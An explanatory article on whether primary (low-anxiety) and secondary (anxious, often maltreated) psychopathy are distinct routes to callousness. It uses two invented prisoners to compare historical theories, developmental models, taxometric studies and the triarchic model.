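# Primary and secondary psychopathy: two routes to callous behaviour

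## What psychopathy, callousness and the two variants mean

Psychopathy is a pattern of callousness, manipulation, impulsiveness and antisocial conduct, which psychologists usually score using an interview and the person's records. No psychiatric body recognises a diagnosis called psychopathy, but courts and prisons use the scores to make decisions. Clinicians have argued since the 1940s about whether psychopathy is one condition or several. The best-known proposal separates a primary variant, marked by little anxiety, from a secondary variant, marked by high anxiety and often a history of abuse or neglect.

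Adam and Ben are two invented prisoners. Each talked his way into an elderly neighbour's house, took her savings, and broke her wrist when she reached for the phone. Neither shows any concern for his victim. Adam sleeps well and was relaxed at his trial, and his mother remembers that even at three he seemed not to notice when another child was crying. Ben has worried for as long as he can remember. His stepfather beat him for years, and his teachers remember that he cried easily until he was about nine and then stopped.

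The same thing may have gone wrong in both men, in which case Ben's anxiety is a separate problem. If different things have gone wrong, a callousness score combines two different conditions in one measure.

### The Psychopathy Checklist

Most research on psychopathy in adult offenders uses the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed in prisons. A trained rater interviews the person, reads their file, and scores each of 20 items 0 (not present), 1 (present to some extent) or 2 (fully present). Totals run from 0 to 40.

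The usual cut-off for calling someone psychopathic is a score of 30, according to Noba's *Psychopathy*, a university teaching module. But European offenders score lower on average, and *A Latent Profile Analysis of Violent Offenders Based on PCL-R Factor Scores* (Lehmann, Neumann and colleagues, 2019) cites a proposal to use 25 in German-speaking countries. Raters who have only the file also tend to give lower scores, and *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance* gives 25 as a common research cut-off for file-only ratings. None of these cut-offs marks a natural boundary, since most of the statistical evidence suggests that people differ in psychopathy by degree, as they do in height.

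Most of the items fall into two groups, called factors. Factor 1 has eight items on how a person feels and deals with others: glib charm, grandiosity, lying, conning, lack of remorse, shallow feeling, lack of empathy and refusal to accept responsibility. Factor 2 has ten items on an unstable and antisocial life, such as impulsiveness, living off other people, early behaviour problems and a varied criminal record. Two items, on promiscuity and short marriages, belong to neither factor. Researchers often split each factor into two facets: Interpersonal and Affective for Factor 1, and Lifestyle and Antisocial for Factor 2.

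The factors correlate at only about 0.5. People high on Factor 1 tend to be narcissistic. Once researchers statistically remove the overlap with Factor 2, they also tend to be somewhat less fearful and distressed than other people. Factor 2 is associated with impulsiveness, angry retaliation, drug problems and, if anything, more anxiety.

For Adam and Ben, the most important thing about Hare's checklist is that it leaves out absence of nervousness. The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose 1941 book *The Mask of Sanity* shaped the modern concept of psychopathy, included it among his 16 criteria. Hare dropped it along with Cleckley's other signs of good adjustment because they tended not to correlate with the remaining items. Anxious and calm men can therefore both reach 30, and a sizeable share of high scorers are anxious. Whether these anxious high scorers are "really" psychopathic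 depends partly on whether one uses Cleckley's definition or Hare's, and data can't settle that part of the dispute.

### Callous-unemotional traits in children

In children and adolescents, researchers usually measure callous-unemotional (CU) traits: low empathy, lack of guilt and shallow feeling. These correspond to the emotional part of adult psychopathy and leave out the grandiosity and impulsiveness.

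Researchers mostly measure callous-unemotional (CU) traits with two questionnaires. The Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits has 24 items in three subscales: callousness (not caring who gets hurt), uncaring (not caring about doing well at school, for example) and unemotional (not showing feelings to others). The Antisocial Process Screening Device is broader, and only some of its 20 items concern CU traits. Parents or teachers fill it in for children aged 6 to 13.

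The quality of measurement varies. Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues (2026), in *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits*, studied two groups of twins. For 1,196 American children, they had 22 items of the Inventory, with an internal consistency of 0.78 (a measure of how strongly the items are related to each other; researchers usually want 0.7 or more). For 13,486 British children, they had seven items from two other questionnaires, with an internal consistency of 0.56. Parents, mostly mothers, answered the questions in both groups. A parent can report that a child never shows feelings, but it is much harder to know whether the child has little feeling to show or has learned that showing it brings trouble, which is close to the difference between Adam and Ben.

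CU traits have also entered the official manuals. DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, lets clinicians add the specifier "with limited prosocial emotions" to a diagnosis of conduct disorder, a childhood pattern of aggression, theft and serious rule-breaking. The specifier requires at least two of four signs: lack of remorse or guilt, callous lack of empathy, lack of concern about performance, and shallow or deficient emotion. According to *Limited prosocial emotions (LPE) specifier in conduct disorder and offending behavior*, the signs must last at least 12 months and appear across several relationships and settings. The list closely follows four items of the Antisocial Process Screening Device, which *Boys with conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits* identifies as its basis. Clinicians can rate the four signs from interviews with the young person and a parent, using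 the Clinical Assessment of Prosocial Emotions, as in *Parenting Under Pressure*.

The World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, has a similar specifier. Its entry *6C91.00 Conduct-dissocial disorder, childhood onset with limited prosocial emotions* (2026) adds a relative indifference to punishment and discounts remorse that appears only after the child is caught. ICD-11 also applies the specifier to oppositional defiant disorder, a milder pattern of defiance and hostility. Tomlinson and colleagues take this as recognition that CU traits matter beyond conduct disorder.

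None of the four DSM-5 signs concerns anxiety or abuse, so a child of either variant can qualify. But for adults, the manual's alternative scheme for personality disorders has a "psychopathic features" specifier, which *Personality disorders and violence* describes as a label for antisocial adults who are low in anxiety and socially assertive. Ben could have met the childhood specifier at ten but not the adult one at thirty, even if he was still just as callous.

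### Anxiety, fear and bad behaviour

Anxiety, which separates the two variants, is different from fear. Fear is a response to a particular threat. When a dog lunges, a person's heart races, they run or freeze, and the feeling passes. Anxiety is more diffuse and can last for days with nothing present to explain it. Psychologists also distinguish state anxiety, which is how tense someone is at the moment, from trait anxiety, a lasting tendency to worry and feel distress. Studies of the variants normally use trait anxiety.

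In *Fearless but anxious?*, Hofmann, Schneider and Mokros (2021) criticize psychopathy researchers for often treating fear and anxiety as the same thing, and they find no agreed standard for measuring either. Studies of anxiety mostly rely on questionnaires, while studies of fear more often record sweating, heart rate or the startle reflex, and few of the fear studies also ask what the person felt. A low score on a worry questionnaire therefore doesn't establish that someone is fearless, because a person who hardly ever worries might still jump when a dog lunges.

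Callousness and antisocial conduct can also occur without each other. Callousness is a lack of concern for what happens to other people, while antisocial conduct is behaviour such as stealing, lying or hitting. Some adolescents have stable callous–unemotional (CU) traits and no symptoms of conduct disorder, and *Stability Subtypes of Callous–Unemotional Traits and Conduct Disorder Symptoms and Their Correlates* describes them as functioning well. Many others get into fights and are sorry afterwards.

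The same split appears among adults with serious convictions. Lehmann and colleagues sorted 215 violent offenders from Berlin by their scores on the four PCL-R facets. One group of 38 men, which they call callous-conning, scored high on the interpersonal and emotional items but not on the antisocial ones. Another group of 57 had the opposite profile.

Raters infer a lack of concern from what a person says and does, ideally using records that span years, because they can't observe it directly. The callous phenotype is the pattern of uncaring behaviour they can observe, whatever produced it. Adam and Ben share a callous phenotype, but whether they share any of its underlying causes is an open question.

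### Three meanings of "primary" and "secondary"

Researchers use this pair of words in three ways, and readers who miss the switch will misread a good part of the literature.

The oldest use, from the psychiatrist Benjamin Karpman in the 1940s, is about groups of people. Researchers take people who score high on psychopathy or CU traits and separate them by anxiety, and sometimes also by childhood trauma. *The Emotionally Sensitive Child-Adverse Parenting Experiences-Allostatic (Over)Load (ESCAPE-AL) Model* (Kimonis, 2023) lists many other names for the two groups, including "idiopathic" and "true" for the calm one and "symptomatic" and "neurotic" for the anxious one. The two groups often have the same level of CU traits, so a clinician can't tell them apart by the callousness score alone.

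Other authors use the terms for the two PCL-R factors. In *General trust impedes perception of self-reported primary psychopathy in thin slices*, "primary psychopathy" means callous feeling and a manipulative style, and "secondary psychopathy" means an erratic, impulsive and antisocial way of life. *Effects of Primary and Secondary Psychopathy on Deontological and Utilitarian Response Tendencies* combines the two uses. It takes the terms from the two-factor model, but links primary psychopathy to low anxiety and biological causes, and secondary psychopathy to high anxiety and social disadvantage.

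People equate the variants with the factors because Factor 1 does lean towards low anxiety and Factor 2 towards high anxiety. Hofmann and colleagues report the view that the two roughly match, but Lehmann and colleagues call that mapping "simplistic". They point to an earlier study of high-scoring offenders in which a clearly primary group also had very high scores on the Antisocial facet, which belongs to Factor 2. They are not neutral here, since their co-author Hare has long defended the antisocial items as part of psychopathy. But their objection is sound even without that study, because a factor is a scale on which everyone has a score, while a variant is a group of people with high overall scores. For example, the 38 callous-conning men in Berlin lean towards Factor 1, but their average total was 18, far too low to put them in either variant.

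The Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale adds a third use. Michael Levenson and two colleagues published it in 1995 for people outside prisons and hospitals, and tested it on 487 undergraduates. Respondents rate 26 statements on a four-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The "primary" scale consists of 16 statements about manipulating people and not caring about them, and the "secondary" scale consists of ten about weak control over one's own behaviour. Levenson modelled the instrument partly on the PCL-R, but when other researchers gave both to prisoners, the scores correlated only weakly to moderately.

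Suppose Ben now takes all the tests. His PCL-R total is 30, made up of 15 out of 16 on Factor 1, 12 out of 20 on Factor 2, and 3 from the two items that belong to neither factor. On the Levenson questionnaire, he admits to being bored, rash and always in trouble. He denies using people, but his interviewer and his file contradict this.

| What the label refers to | Ben's invented result | Label |
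|---|---|---|
| Variant, split by anxiety | PCL-R total of 30; more trait anxiety than 95% of prisoners | Secondary |
| PCL-R factors | Factor 1 near the maximum; Factor 2 about average for his prison | "Primary" |
| Levenson scales | 24 on the "primary" scale (range 16 to 64); 34 on the "secondary" scale (range 10 to 40) | "Secondary" |

Even where two of the labels agree, the agreement is a coincidence. Ben is secondary in the table's top row because he is anxious, and in the bottom row because he says he is impulsive. Adam, who hardly worries, could easily have a higher Factor 2 score than Ben. If a researcher finds that "secondary psychopathy" on the Levenson scale predicts risky choices among students, that is evidence about impulsive students, not about people whom abuse has made anxious and callous.

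### Equifinality and phenocopy

Two terms from biology and medicine help in comparing Adam and Ben. Equifinality means reaching the same outcome from different starting points and by different processes. Anaemia is an example. One woman is anaemic because heavy periods have drained her iron, and another because her gut can't absorb vitamin B12. Both are pale and tired, with too little haemoglobin in their blood. Iron tablets will help the first woman but won't treat the other's B12 deficiency, so a doctor who checks only the haemoglobin count may well prescribe the wrong treatment.

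A phenocopy is an environmentally caused condition that looks like one with a mainly genetic cause. If one child is born deaf because of an inherited gene variant and another loses his hearing to meningitis, a basic hearing test may not distinguish them. The second child's deafness is a phenocopy of the first's. Tomlinson and colleagues report the suggestion that secondary CU traits develop as an adaptation to adversity and are a "behavioral phenocopy" of primary ones. A related term, acquired callousness, means callousness that develops in response to trauma, for instance because the child becomes emotionally numb.

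Equifinality could hold here even if secondary callousness is not a phenocopy. Kimonis proposes that children on the secondary path are unusually sensitive from birth, and that this sensitivity is why harsh parenting damages them so badly. If so, Adam and Ben became callous by different routes, but something inborn contributed to both, and it would be misleading to call Ben's callousness an environmental copy of a genetic condition. Evidence that secondary CU traits are partly heritable would count against a strict phenocopy account but not against the idea of two routes.

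Ben's history doesn't establish equifinality either. The beatings may have made him callous, or they may have made him anxious without affecting a callousness he would have had anyway.

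## The case for two routes to callousness

Benjamin Karpman, who worked at a public psychiatric hospital in Washington, DC, thought a doctor could often decide between these possibilities by looking for the motive. Most psychiatrists in the 1940s diagnosed psychopathy from conduct, so a patient who stole, lied and felt no remorse counted as a psychopath. Karpman objected that two people can do the same thing for different reasons. If one man robs a house for the money and another to relieve a rage he can't bear, a diagnosis based on the robbery gives two disorders the same name.

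One of Karpman's patients was Sylvia Budd, whose case Kimonis retells. Sylvia had tantrums in kindergarten and was playing truant at six. She stole, set fires, lied constantly, and attacked other children and animals with weapons, apparently without remorse. Her mother had tried several times to abort the pregnancy, and sent Sylvia at five weeks old to a day nursery that neglected her. Sylvia later lived in a private home and then a boarding school, where her mother visited two or three times a week. Karpman thought this rejection caused her behaviour. Some of her crimes gained her nothing, such as breaking into a house and burning the clothes inside. He saw them as an outlet for feelings she couldn't otherwise deal with.

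Cases like this led him to identify two features of secondary, or "symptomatic", psychopathy: a psychological cause in the person's surroundings, and "neurosis", by which he meant anxiety, depression and guilt. He could find neither in primary, or "idiopathic", psychopathy. He thought psychotherapy could help secondary psychopaths, but called primary ones "no more trainable than a bear".

Karpman (1948), in *The Myth of the Psychopathic Personality*, went further and wanted psychiatrists to diagnose symptomatic patients with whatever neurosis or psychosis lay behind their conduct, for instance manic-depressive psychosis with antisocial trends. That would leave a small group with virtually no conscience, guilt or generous feeling, whose condition he called anethopathy. Psychiatrists could then leave the term "psychopathic personality" to lay people. Karpman would have said that Ben has a neurosis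 and behaves like a psychopath, not that he is a second kind of psychopath.

His evidence was thin. Kimonis points out that he didn't describe Sylvia's anxiety symptoms and only conjectured that neurotic conflicts caused her crimes. He also identified primary psychopaths partly by failing to find a psychological cause, so a psychiatrist who takes hurried histories will diagnose more of them than one who takes careful histories. Later writers looked for a better way to tell the two types apart than a psychiatrist's reading of motives.

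### Later versions of the distinction

The British psychologist Ronald Blackburn based his types on personality scores. Zwaanswijk, van Geel and colleagues summarise his 1975 study of male offenders without psychosis in *Variants of psychopathy, and the dependence on gender, age, and ethnic background*. One of his types was low in neuroticism, the tendency to have negative feelings, while another was anxious, depressed and impulsive. Blackburn's theory also allows that the two types might have different prognoses, according to a 2003 conference poster, *Primary versus secondary psychopaths*.

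Blackburn's approach let other researchers look for the same types without guessing at hidden conflicts. Zwaanswijk and colleagues link his calm type to the "more genetically-based" kind of psychopathy, but personality scores can't establish this because they describe only what someone is like now.

In *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy* (1995), the American psychologist Linda Mealey used a model from game theory, the Prisoner's Dilemma, to explain why evolution would produce people without guilt. In this game, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but if both cheat they end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Guilt and affection keep most people cooperating, which benefits them in the long run because others learn whom to trust. However, cheats can also do well when most people are trusting.

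As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that honest people earn 4 points per encounter and a lone cheat earns 10. Each additional percentage point of cheats in the population makes people warier, which lowers every cheat's earnings by 1 point. Cheats then do better than honest people until they make up 6% of the population, and worse beyond that, so natural selection would keep their share near 6%. Cheating can persist at a low level in this way.

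Mealey thought people came to fill this niche in two ways. Primary sociopaths (her word for psychopaths) have an extreme form of an inherited predisposition that varies across the population. They lack love, shame, guilt and empathy, they cheat for most of their lives, and they should turn up at about the same low rate in every society and social class. Secondary sociopaths have a less extreme predisposition, and whether they become cheats depends on their childhood. Neglect and erratic discipline leave a boy with poor social skills, the popular children reject him, and he joins other rejected children who reward delinquency. The number of secondary sociopaths should therefore rise and fall with social conditions.

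Modern researchers often cite Mealey as a forerunner, but her secondary sociopath isn't much like Ben. Mealey's sociopath has normal anxiety and emotional capacities, and he cheats because cheating is the best strategy open to him. It isn't clear that he is callous.

Ben is much more like the patient described by the psychologist Stephen Porter. *Without Conscience or Without Active Conscience* (Porter, 1996) proposed that some psychopaths never had the capacity to develop a conscience, while others were developing one normally until repeated abuse "deactivated" it. Porter compared the second condition to post-traumatic stress disorder and classed it as a dissociative disorder, in which a person's feelings become cut off from their thoughts and actions. On this theory, Ben could once have felt sorry for his neighbour, and perhaps still could if something reconnected him with his feelings.

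An obvious test is whether secondary psychopaths report more dissociation, such as feeling unreal or detached from themselves. Kimonis concludes that studies have mostly failed to find this consistently, although Cecil and colleagues found it in a 2018 study of high-risk young people. The lack of consistent evidence is a problem for Porter's classification of the disorder, but less so for the broader idea that abuse can teach a child to stop feeling.

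These authors largely agree about Adam, whom they would all describe as a calm man with little capacity for remorse. They disagree more about Ben:

| Account of the secondary type | What is inherited | What is acquired | What the person still feels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpman | Nothing in particular | Neurotic conflicts, usually from rejection | Anxiety, depression and guilt |
| Blackburn | Personality scores can't show this | Personality scores can't show this | Marked anxiety and depression |
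| Mealey | A moderate leaning towards cheating | Cheating as a way to compete | The normal social emotions |
| Porter | A normal capacity for conscience | Detachment from feeling, after abuse | Distress, with conscience switched off |

### How a child might fail to learn concern

Knowing how children normally come to care about others helps explain what could go wrong in the primary route. Mealey uses an account by the psychologist Martin Hoffman. A baby who hears another child crying becomes upset, before it can tell its own distress from the other child's. Anything that stops the crying also relieves the baby, so comforting people is rewarding from early on. During the second year, the child begins to understand that other people have feelings of their own, and its distress at their crying gradually turns into concern for them. Eventually, even the thought of hurting someone makes the child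 feel bad.

Suppose Adam, at three, pushes a boy off a swing and the boy howls. Most children would find this unpleasant and would be a little less likely to push someone next time. Adam barely notices, so he has nothing unpleasant to connect with the push. After a few hundred such incidents, he has learned that pushing gets him the swing, but he hasn't learned, as other children have, that hurting people feels bad.

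His parents could try to compensate by punishing him. But Mealey argues that primary sociopaths are also hard to teach this way, because their nervous systems are under-aroused and they don't readily become anxious about punishment. They can learn well under other conditions, but they do badly on tasks where they must hold back to avoid a penalty. David Lykken tested this idea in 1957. Karpman said that neither punishment nor tender care had made any difference to one primary patient.

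Adam can still understand people. He can work out what his elderly neighbour believes, what she is afraid of, and which story will get him through her door. Mealey thinks people like him may even predict others well, because they rely on what people generally do and don't let sympathy influence their guesses.

Kimonis cites two current models of this route. In the Responsiveness, Emotional Attention, and Learning (REAL) model, Mark Dadds and Paul Frick start from a child who pays too little attention to other people's emotions and responds too little to them. In the Sensitivity to Threat and Affiliative Reward (STAR) model, Rebecca Waller and Nicholas Wagner propose that the child inherits both fearlessness and a weak interest in closeness to others. The weak interest in closeness is important because a fearless child who enjoys being close to people could just as easily grow up to be a kind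 firefighter.

Waller and Wagner also give parents a role. A fearless, distant child is hard to discipline and returns little affection, so his parents may become harsher and colder, which leaves him with even fewer chances to learn to care. The primary route therefore doesn't have to be purely genetic. Its defining claim is that the child was unresponsive first, and that bad parenting isn't needed to explain why. Consistent with this, Cecil and colleagues found that most young people with the primary variant had secure attachments to their parents.

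### How a sensitive child might become callous

On the two-route view, Ben started with almost the opposite temperament. Kimonis calls her account of his route the ESCAPE-AL model, short for Emotionally Sensitive Child, Adverse Parenting Experiences and Allostatic (Over)Load. It begins with a baby who reacts strongly to small things, such as an unfamiliar face or a noise, and is slow to calm down. As a toddler he is "difficult", and later he becomes irritable and flies into rages over minor frustrations. Parents at her clinic in Sydney often say that living with such a child is like walking on eggshells.

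She includes this temperament because older theories couldn't explain why so few maltreated children become callous. She cites estimates that parents maltreat between 10% and 36% of children, and that only a small minority of these children develop anything like the secondary variant. Maltreatment alone therefore can't explain cases like Ben's.

The next step is frightening care. A parent who is exhausted or has experienced violence may respond to the child's outbursts by shouting, hitting or withdrawing. This upsets the child more, and the parent becomes harsher in response. A frightened child would normally run to a parent, but this child is afraid of the parent and so has no reliable way of getting comfort. Psychologists call this disorganized attachment.

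When something threatens a child, his body releases cortisol and other hormones, and a warm parent helps bring him back to normal. Without one, his body has to deal with the stress alone. The adjustments that keep the body stable under changing demands are called allostasis. If they happen too often, they cause cumulative wear, called allostatic load. At some point the system can no longer cope, which is called allostatic overload. Kimonis argues that children on the secondary path are especially likely to reach this point, because they face more extreme treatment than other children with behaviour problems, react to it more intensely, and have nobody to calm them.

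The last step is from chronic stress to callousness, and here there are two competing explanations.

In the theory of acquired callousness, which builds on Porter's work, the American psychologist Patricia Kerig treats callousness as something a child learns in order to cope. If crying makes Ben's stepfather hit harder, and feeling frightened all evening is unbearable, Ben is better off not feeling much. Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues (2023), in *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, connect the theory with John Bowlby's observation that young children separated from their parents are upset and helpless at first but may eventually become detached. They suggest that a mask of callousness helps a child manage overwhelming emotions in the short term but makes it harder to form healthy relationships later.

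Kerig and colleagues tested part of this theory in *Nothing really matters* (2012), a study of 208 boys and 68 girls from two juvenile detention centres. They interviewed the young people about trauma and gave them questionnaires on emotional numbing and CU traits. As Pasalich and colleagues report, numbing helped account for the association between high CU traits and betrayal trauma, which is harm done by someone close. This is what Kerig would expect, but a single round of questionnaires can't show that the numbing came before the callousness. The two scales may also overlap, since someone who rarely feels or shows anything could score high on both.

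Kimonis thinks the callousness results from damage. In her model, extreme stress early in life overwhelms the child and injures his developing stress system and parts of the brain that deal with emotion and self-control. On this account, Ben became callous because his capacity to respond normally wore out, not because he worked out that it was safer to stop feeling.

The difference could matter a lot for treatment. If Kerig is right, Ben's concern for other people may still be there, and might return once he feels safe enough to tolerate fear and sadness. If Kimonis is right, recovery might also depend on how far his stress system can repair itself. Both could be partly right, since a child under that much strain has good reason to learn to detach.

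To support her account, Kimonis cites a study of 232 incarcerated adolescents in which the secondary group had the highest ratio of cortisol to DHEA, a hormone that helps the body recover from stress. A high ratio is a sign of chronic stress. Results for cortisol alone are mixed: one study found low morning levels in three-year-olds with the secondary variant, while another found no differences in afternoon levels between groups of antisocial adolescents. The ratio result is clearer, but it shows only that the secondary group was under strain, which Kerig would also expect. The step from a worn-down stress system to callousness is the least developed part of the model, because chronic stress can also leave people depressed, ill or frightened without making them callous.

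The evidence on temperament is also weaker than the model needs. Kostas Fanti and Kimonis found that children with the secondary variant at age three were more likely than ordinary children to have had a difficult temperament in their first six months. But they didn't differ from children with the primary variant, or from children with behaviour problems and no CU traits. If difficult babies are common in all three groups, a difficult temperament alone can't explain why some of them take the secondary route. Kimonis would say that "difficult" is too crude a measure of sensitivity. That may be true, but then a better measure is needed.

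Kimonis describes it as a paradox that young people with the secondary variant look cold, yet react more strongly than others to signs of distress or threat in some laboratory tasks. This may be because they have trouble identifying what they feel. When the neighbour cried out, Ben's heart may have been pounding, but he may have experienced this as danger or anger, and hit out. That would also fit the finding that people with the secondary variant are prone to violence when they think they have been provoked. Adam, by contrast, may have broken her wrist simply because she was in his way.

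### The phenocopy claim

The psychologists Essi Viding and Eva Kimonis have suggested that secondary CU traits are a phenocopy of primary ones, a term Kimonis traces back to Mealey. The term implies that the two kinds of traits have different causes. Viding and Kimonis also suggest that although Ben behaves like Adam, his underlying emotional responses to other people's fear and pain are different.

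The claim about emotion matters more to the two-route view. If Ben were as unresponsive to distress as Adam, there would be much less reason to call his callousness a copy of Adam's.

There is already some evidence against the claim about causes. Kimonis cites a large twin study by Humayun and colleagues in which genes strongly influenced CU traits in both variants, and she concludes that it calls into question the older idea that one type is inherited and the other environmental. The study couldn't show whether the same genes were involved in both groups, so the sensitivity in her own model could still be what people on the secondary route inherit.

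### What the two-route view has to predict

The distinction was hard to test for most of its history because authors disagreed about who belonged to the secondary group. In 2003, the psychologist Jennifer Skeem and four colleagues reviewed the main theories and derived ways the variants should differ if they exist.

If researchers select one group for being anxious, that group will almost certainly also be more depressed, have lower self-esteem and report more symptoms of trauma, because these tend to go with anxiety. This would be true even if anxiety had nothing to do with why anyone became callous. Researchers therefore need to test for differences that anxiety alone wouldn't produce.

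| Subject | What the two-route view predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping | Calm and anxious groups appear among people with high scores, in different samples and with different measures, and members mostly stay in their group | Anxiety varies smoothly among high scorers, or people often switch groups |
| Causes | Unresponsiveness comes first in the primary group; in the secondary group, sensitivity and frightening care come before callousness | Both groups have similar early temperaments and histories, or the secondary group was callous before the maltreatment |
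| Emotional response | The primary group responds weakly to other people's fear and distress; the secondary group responds normally or strongly | Both groups respond equally weakly |
| Treatment | Each group becomes less callous with treatment aimed at its own route | The same treatment works equally well, or equally badly, for both |

The prediction about grouping is the easiest to test but probably the least decisive. Two causes can produce a smooth spread of scores, much as genes and childhood nutrition both affect height without dividing people into two clusters. Finding two clusters wouldn't prove that there are two routes either. Zwaanswijk and colleagues note that some scholars regard the aggressive, emotionally unstable group in certain studies as another kind of idiopathic psychopath rather than Karpman's secondary type.

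The hard part of testing the prediction about causes is timing, which a prisoner's memories of his childhood can't establish. Researchers would have to follow children from infancy, repeatedly measuring temperament, parenting and concern for others. Kimonis cites evidence that both variants are recognisable by age three, so the time available may be short. She also leaves open whether abuse by someone other than a parent can start the process, and *Parenting and Peer Victimization in the Development of Callous-Unemotional Behaviors* extends the question to bullying by other children.

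Testing the emotional prediction requires a third group of people, who are antisocial but not callous. Many aggressive young people are anxious and quick to see threats. If Ben responds to distress just as they do, we can learn little from his strong response about how he became callous. Kimonis cites two studies that included such a group. Both found somewhat stronger responses in the secondary group, but some of the differences were not statistically significant.

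If Ben improves more than Adam in treatment, that isn't enough to show that they became callous by different routes. Ben might be more willing to turn up because he is unhappier, or his anxiety might improve while his callousness stays the same. A much better test would give both men each of two treatments, one that trains people to notice and respond to others' distress and one that deals with trauma and attachment. If there are two routes, Adam should become less callous mainly with the first treatment, and Ben mainly with the second.

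## The case against two distinct types

Many psychologists would describe Adam and Ben without mentioning types. Both men score high on callousness, Ben also scores high on anxiety, and the two traits may be unrelated. Other researchers believe in types but count three, four or five. The philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen goes further and doubts that people diagnosed with psychopathy lack empathy.

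### Searching for a boundary

Some differences between people are differences of kind, and others are differences of degree. Almost everyone has either two or three copies of chromosome 21, whereas height varies continuously. The American psychologist Paul Meehl developed taxometric methods to tell the two apart when researchers can't see the underlying cause and have only test scores. Researchers in this field call a real category a "taxon".

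One of these methods uses two scores that should both be higher inside the category, such as those for the emotional and antisocial facets of the PCL-R. The researcher lines people up by the first score, cuts the line near the bottom, and calculates how much the people above the cut differ from those below it on the second score. She repeats the calculation, moving the cut up a little each time, until she reaches the top. If the line contains two kinds of people, the difference is largest where the cut separates them best, so a graph of the differences peaks there. If people differ only by degree, the graph dips in the middle.

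Real graphs are rarely this clear, so Guay, Ruscio and colleagues (2007), in *A Taxometric Analysis of the Latent Structure of Psychopathy*, compared theirs with simulations. They had PCL-R ratings of 4,865 male prisoners in Canada and the United States, all based on both an interview and a file. They generated ten artificial samples that contained a real category, modelled on the 927 men who had scored 30 or more, and ten in which people differed only by degree. Then they measured how far the real graph was, on average, from each kind of simulated graph, and combined the two distances in an index:

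Index = distance from the "degree" graphs ÷ (distance from the "degree" graphs + distance from the "category" graphs)

The index runs from 0, a perfect match with a continuum, to 1, a perfect match with a category, and 0.5 supports neither. For the four facets together, it was about 0.27 with two methods. The results also supported a continuum at every level of prison security, and among Black and White prisoners separately.

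Hare co-wrote the paper, which recommends that lawyers stop calling defendants "psychopaths" and describe them as high on measures of psychopathy. Edens, Marcus and colleagues (2006), in *Psychopathic, Not Psychopath*, had already found that psychopathic traits lie on a continuum among 876 prisoners and people in court-ordered drug treatment. *Youth with psychopathy features are not a discrete class* (2007) reports the same for young people, and *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* reports a continuum for CU traits.

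A few earlier studies found a taxon, but Guay and colleagues give good reasons to distrust them. One, by Michael Vasey and colleagues, included 283 schoolchildren, 43 children with severe emotional, behavioural or learning problems, and 60 juvenile offenders whom the researchers added to improve their chances of finding a taxon. Mixing such different groups can create a gap that doesn't exist in the population, much as combining the heights of a primary school class and a basketball team would suggest that people fall into two distinct height groups.

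The results for psychopathy also fit a wider pattern. In *Dimensions over categories*, Haslam, McGrath and colleagues pooled 317 taxometric findings on subjects ranging from depression to handedness. Findings that favoured a continuum outnumbered those that favoured a category by five to one. The average index for a group of personality disorders that includes psychopathy was 0.30.

This evidence counts strongly against a boundary between psychopaths and everyone else. But if the two-route view requires a boundary at all, it is one between calm and anxious people who are high in psychopathy, and these studies didn't test for that. Guay and colleagues even suggest that mixing two subtypes together could hide a real category. They propose repeating the analysis first without the anxious high scorers, then without the calm ones.

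### Callousness and anxiety as separate traits

If calm and anxious psychopaths were two halves of one continuum, we would expect psychopathy scores to be only weakly related to anxiety, which is roughly what researchers find. *Psychopathic Personality* (Skeem, Polaschek and colleagues, 2011) reports that total scores on Hare's checklist, the PCL-R, correlate only weakly, and usually positively, with anxiety and distress. It cites a 1999 paper by William Schmitt and Joseph Newman, who also raised the concern that the checklist labels large numbers of distressed people as psychopathic.

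In 2009, Christopher Patrick, Don Fowles and Robert Krueger proposed the triarchic model, which describes psychopathic people by three traits instead of by type. Boldness means staying calm under pressure, recovering quickly from upsets and being confident in company. Meanness means pursuing what one wants without regard for other people. Disinhibition means acting on impulse, and it tends to come with unstable moods and distress. Patrick and his colleagues treat the traits as building blocks that writers have combined differently in their accounts of psychopathy, not as symptoms of one underlying condition.

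In these terms, Adam is mean and bold, while Ben is mean, disinhibited and not at all bold. Many other prisoners should fall between them.

*The Psychopathic Personality*, a University of Vermont dissertation on 377 adults in the criminal justice system, applied the model to the two variants. The primary and secondary groups differed in negative emotion but not in boldness or meanness. The two-route view predicts similar meanness, because both routes are supposed to lead to callous behaviour. It has more trouble explaining the similar boldness, since the calmer primary group should be bolder.

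Skeem and colleagues reply that a weak overall correlation between psychopathy and anxiety hides the difference between calm and distressed high scorers. But there would be many high scorers of both kinds even if the two traits were completely unrelated, so finding both kinds among prisoners doesn't show that there are two distinct types. Skeem and colleagues also say that the anxious group has a distinctive history and personality, and performs differently on tests. This is better evidence, but some of these differences would appear even if there were no distinct types.

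### Making two variants out of a continuum

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people, callousness and anxiety are unrelated. Scores on each trait follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of people score between 40 and 60 on each trait. We take the 1,000 most callous people and divide them at an anxiety score of 50.

The upper half of a bell curve averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the middle, and the lower half about 0.8 below. Our two groups will therefore average about 58 and 42 on anxiety, a difference of 1.6 standard deviations. They will be equally callous, at about 67.5.

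Suppose everyone also fills in a questionnaire on childhood trauma, and its scores correlate at 0.3 with anxiety and not at all with callousness. The two groups will differ in reported trauma by 0.3 × 1.6, or about half a standard deviation. Even a study with 50 people in each group would find a statistically significant difference about two times in three.

| Group | Callousness | Anxiety | Reported trauma |
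|---|---|---|---|
| Callous tenth, anxious half | 67.5 | 58 | 52.4 |
| Callous tenth, calm half | 67.5 | 42 | 47.6 |
| Everyone else, anxious half | 48 | 58 | 52.4 |
| Everyone else, calm half | 48 | 42 | 47.6 |

This population contains no types, and trauma has made nobody in it callous. A researcher who saw only the first two rows could still easily report finding primary and secondary psychopathy, because the two groups are equally callous but one is more anxious and reports more trauma. The groups would also differ on anything else that tends to accompany anxiety.

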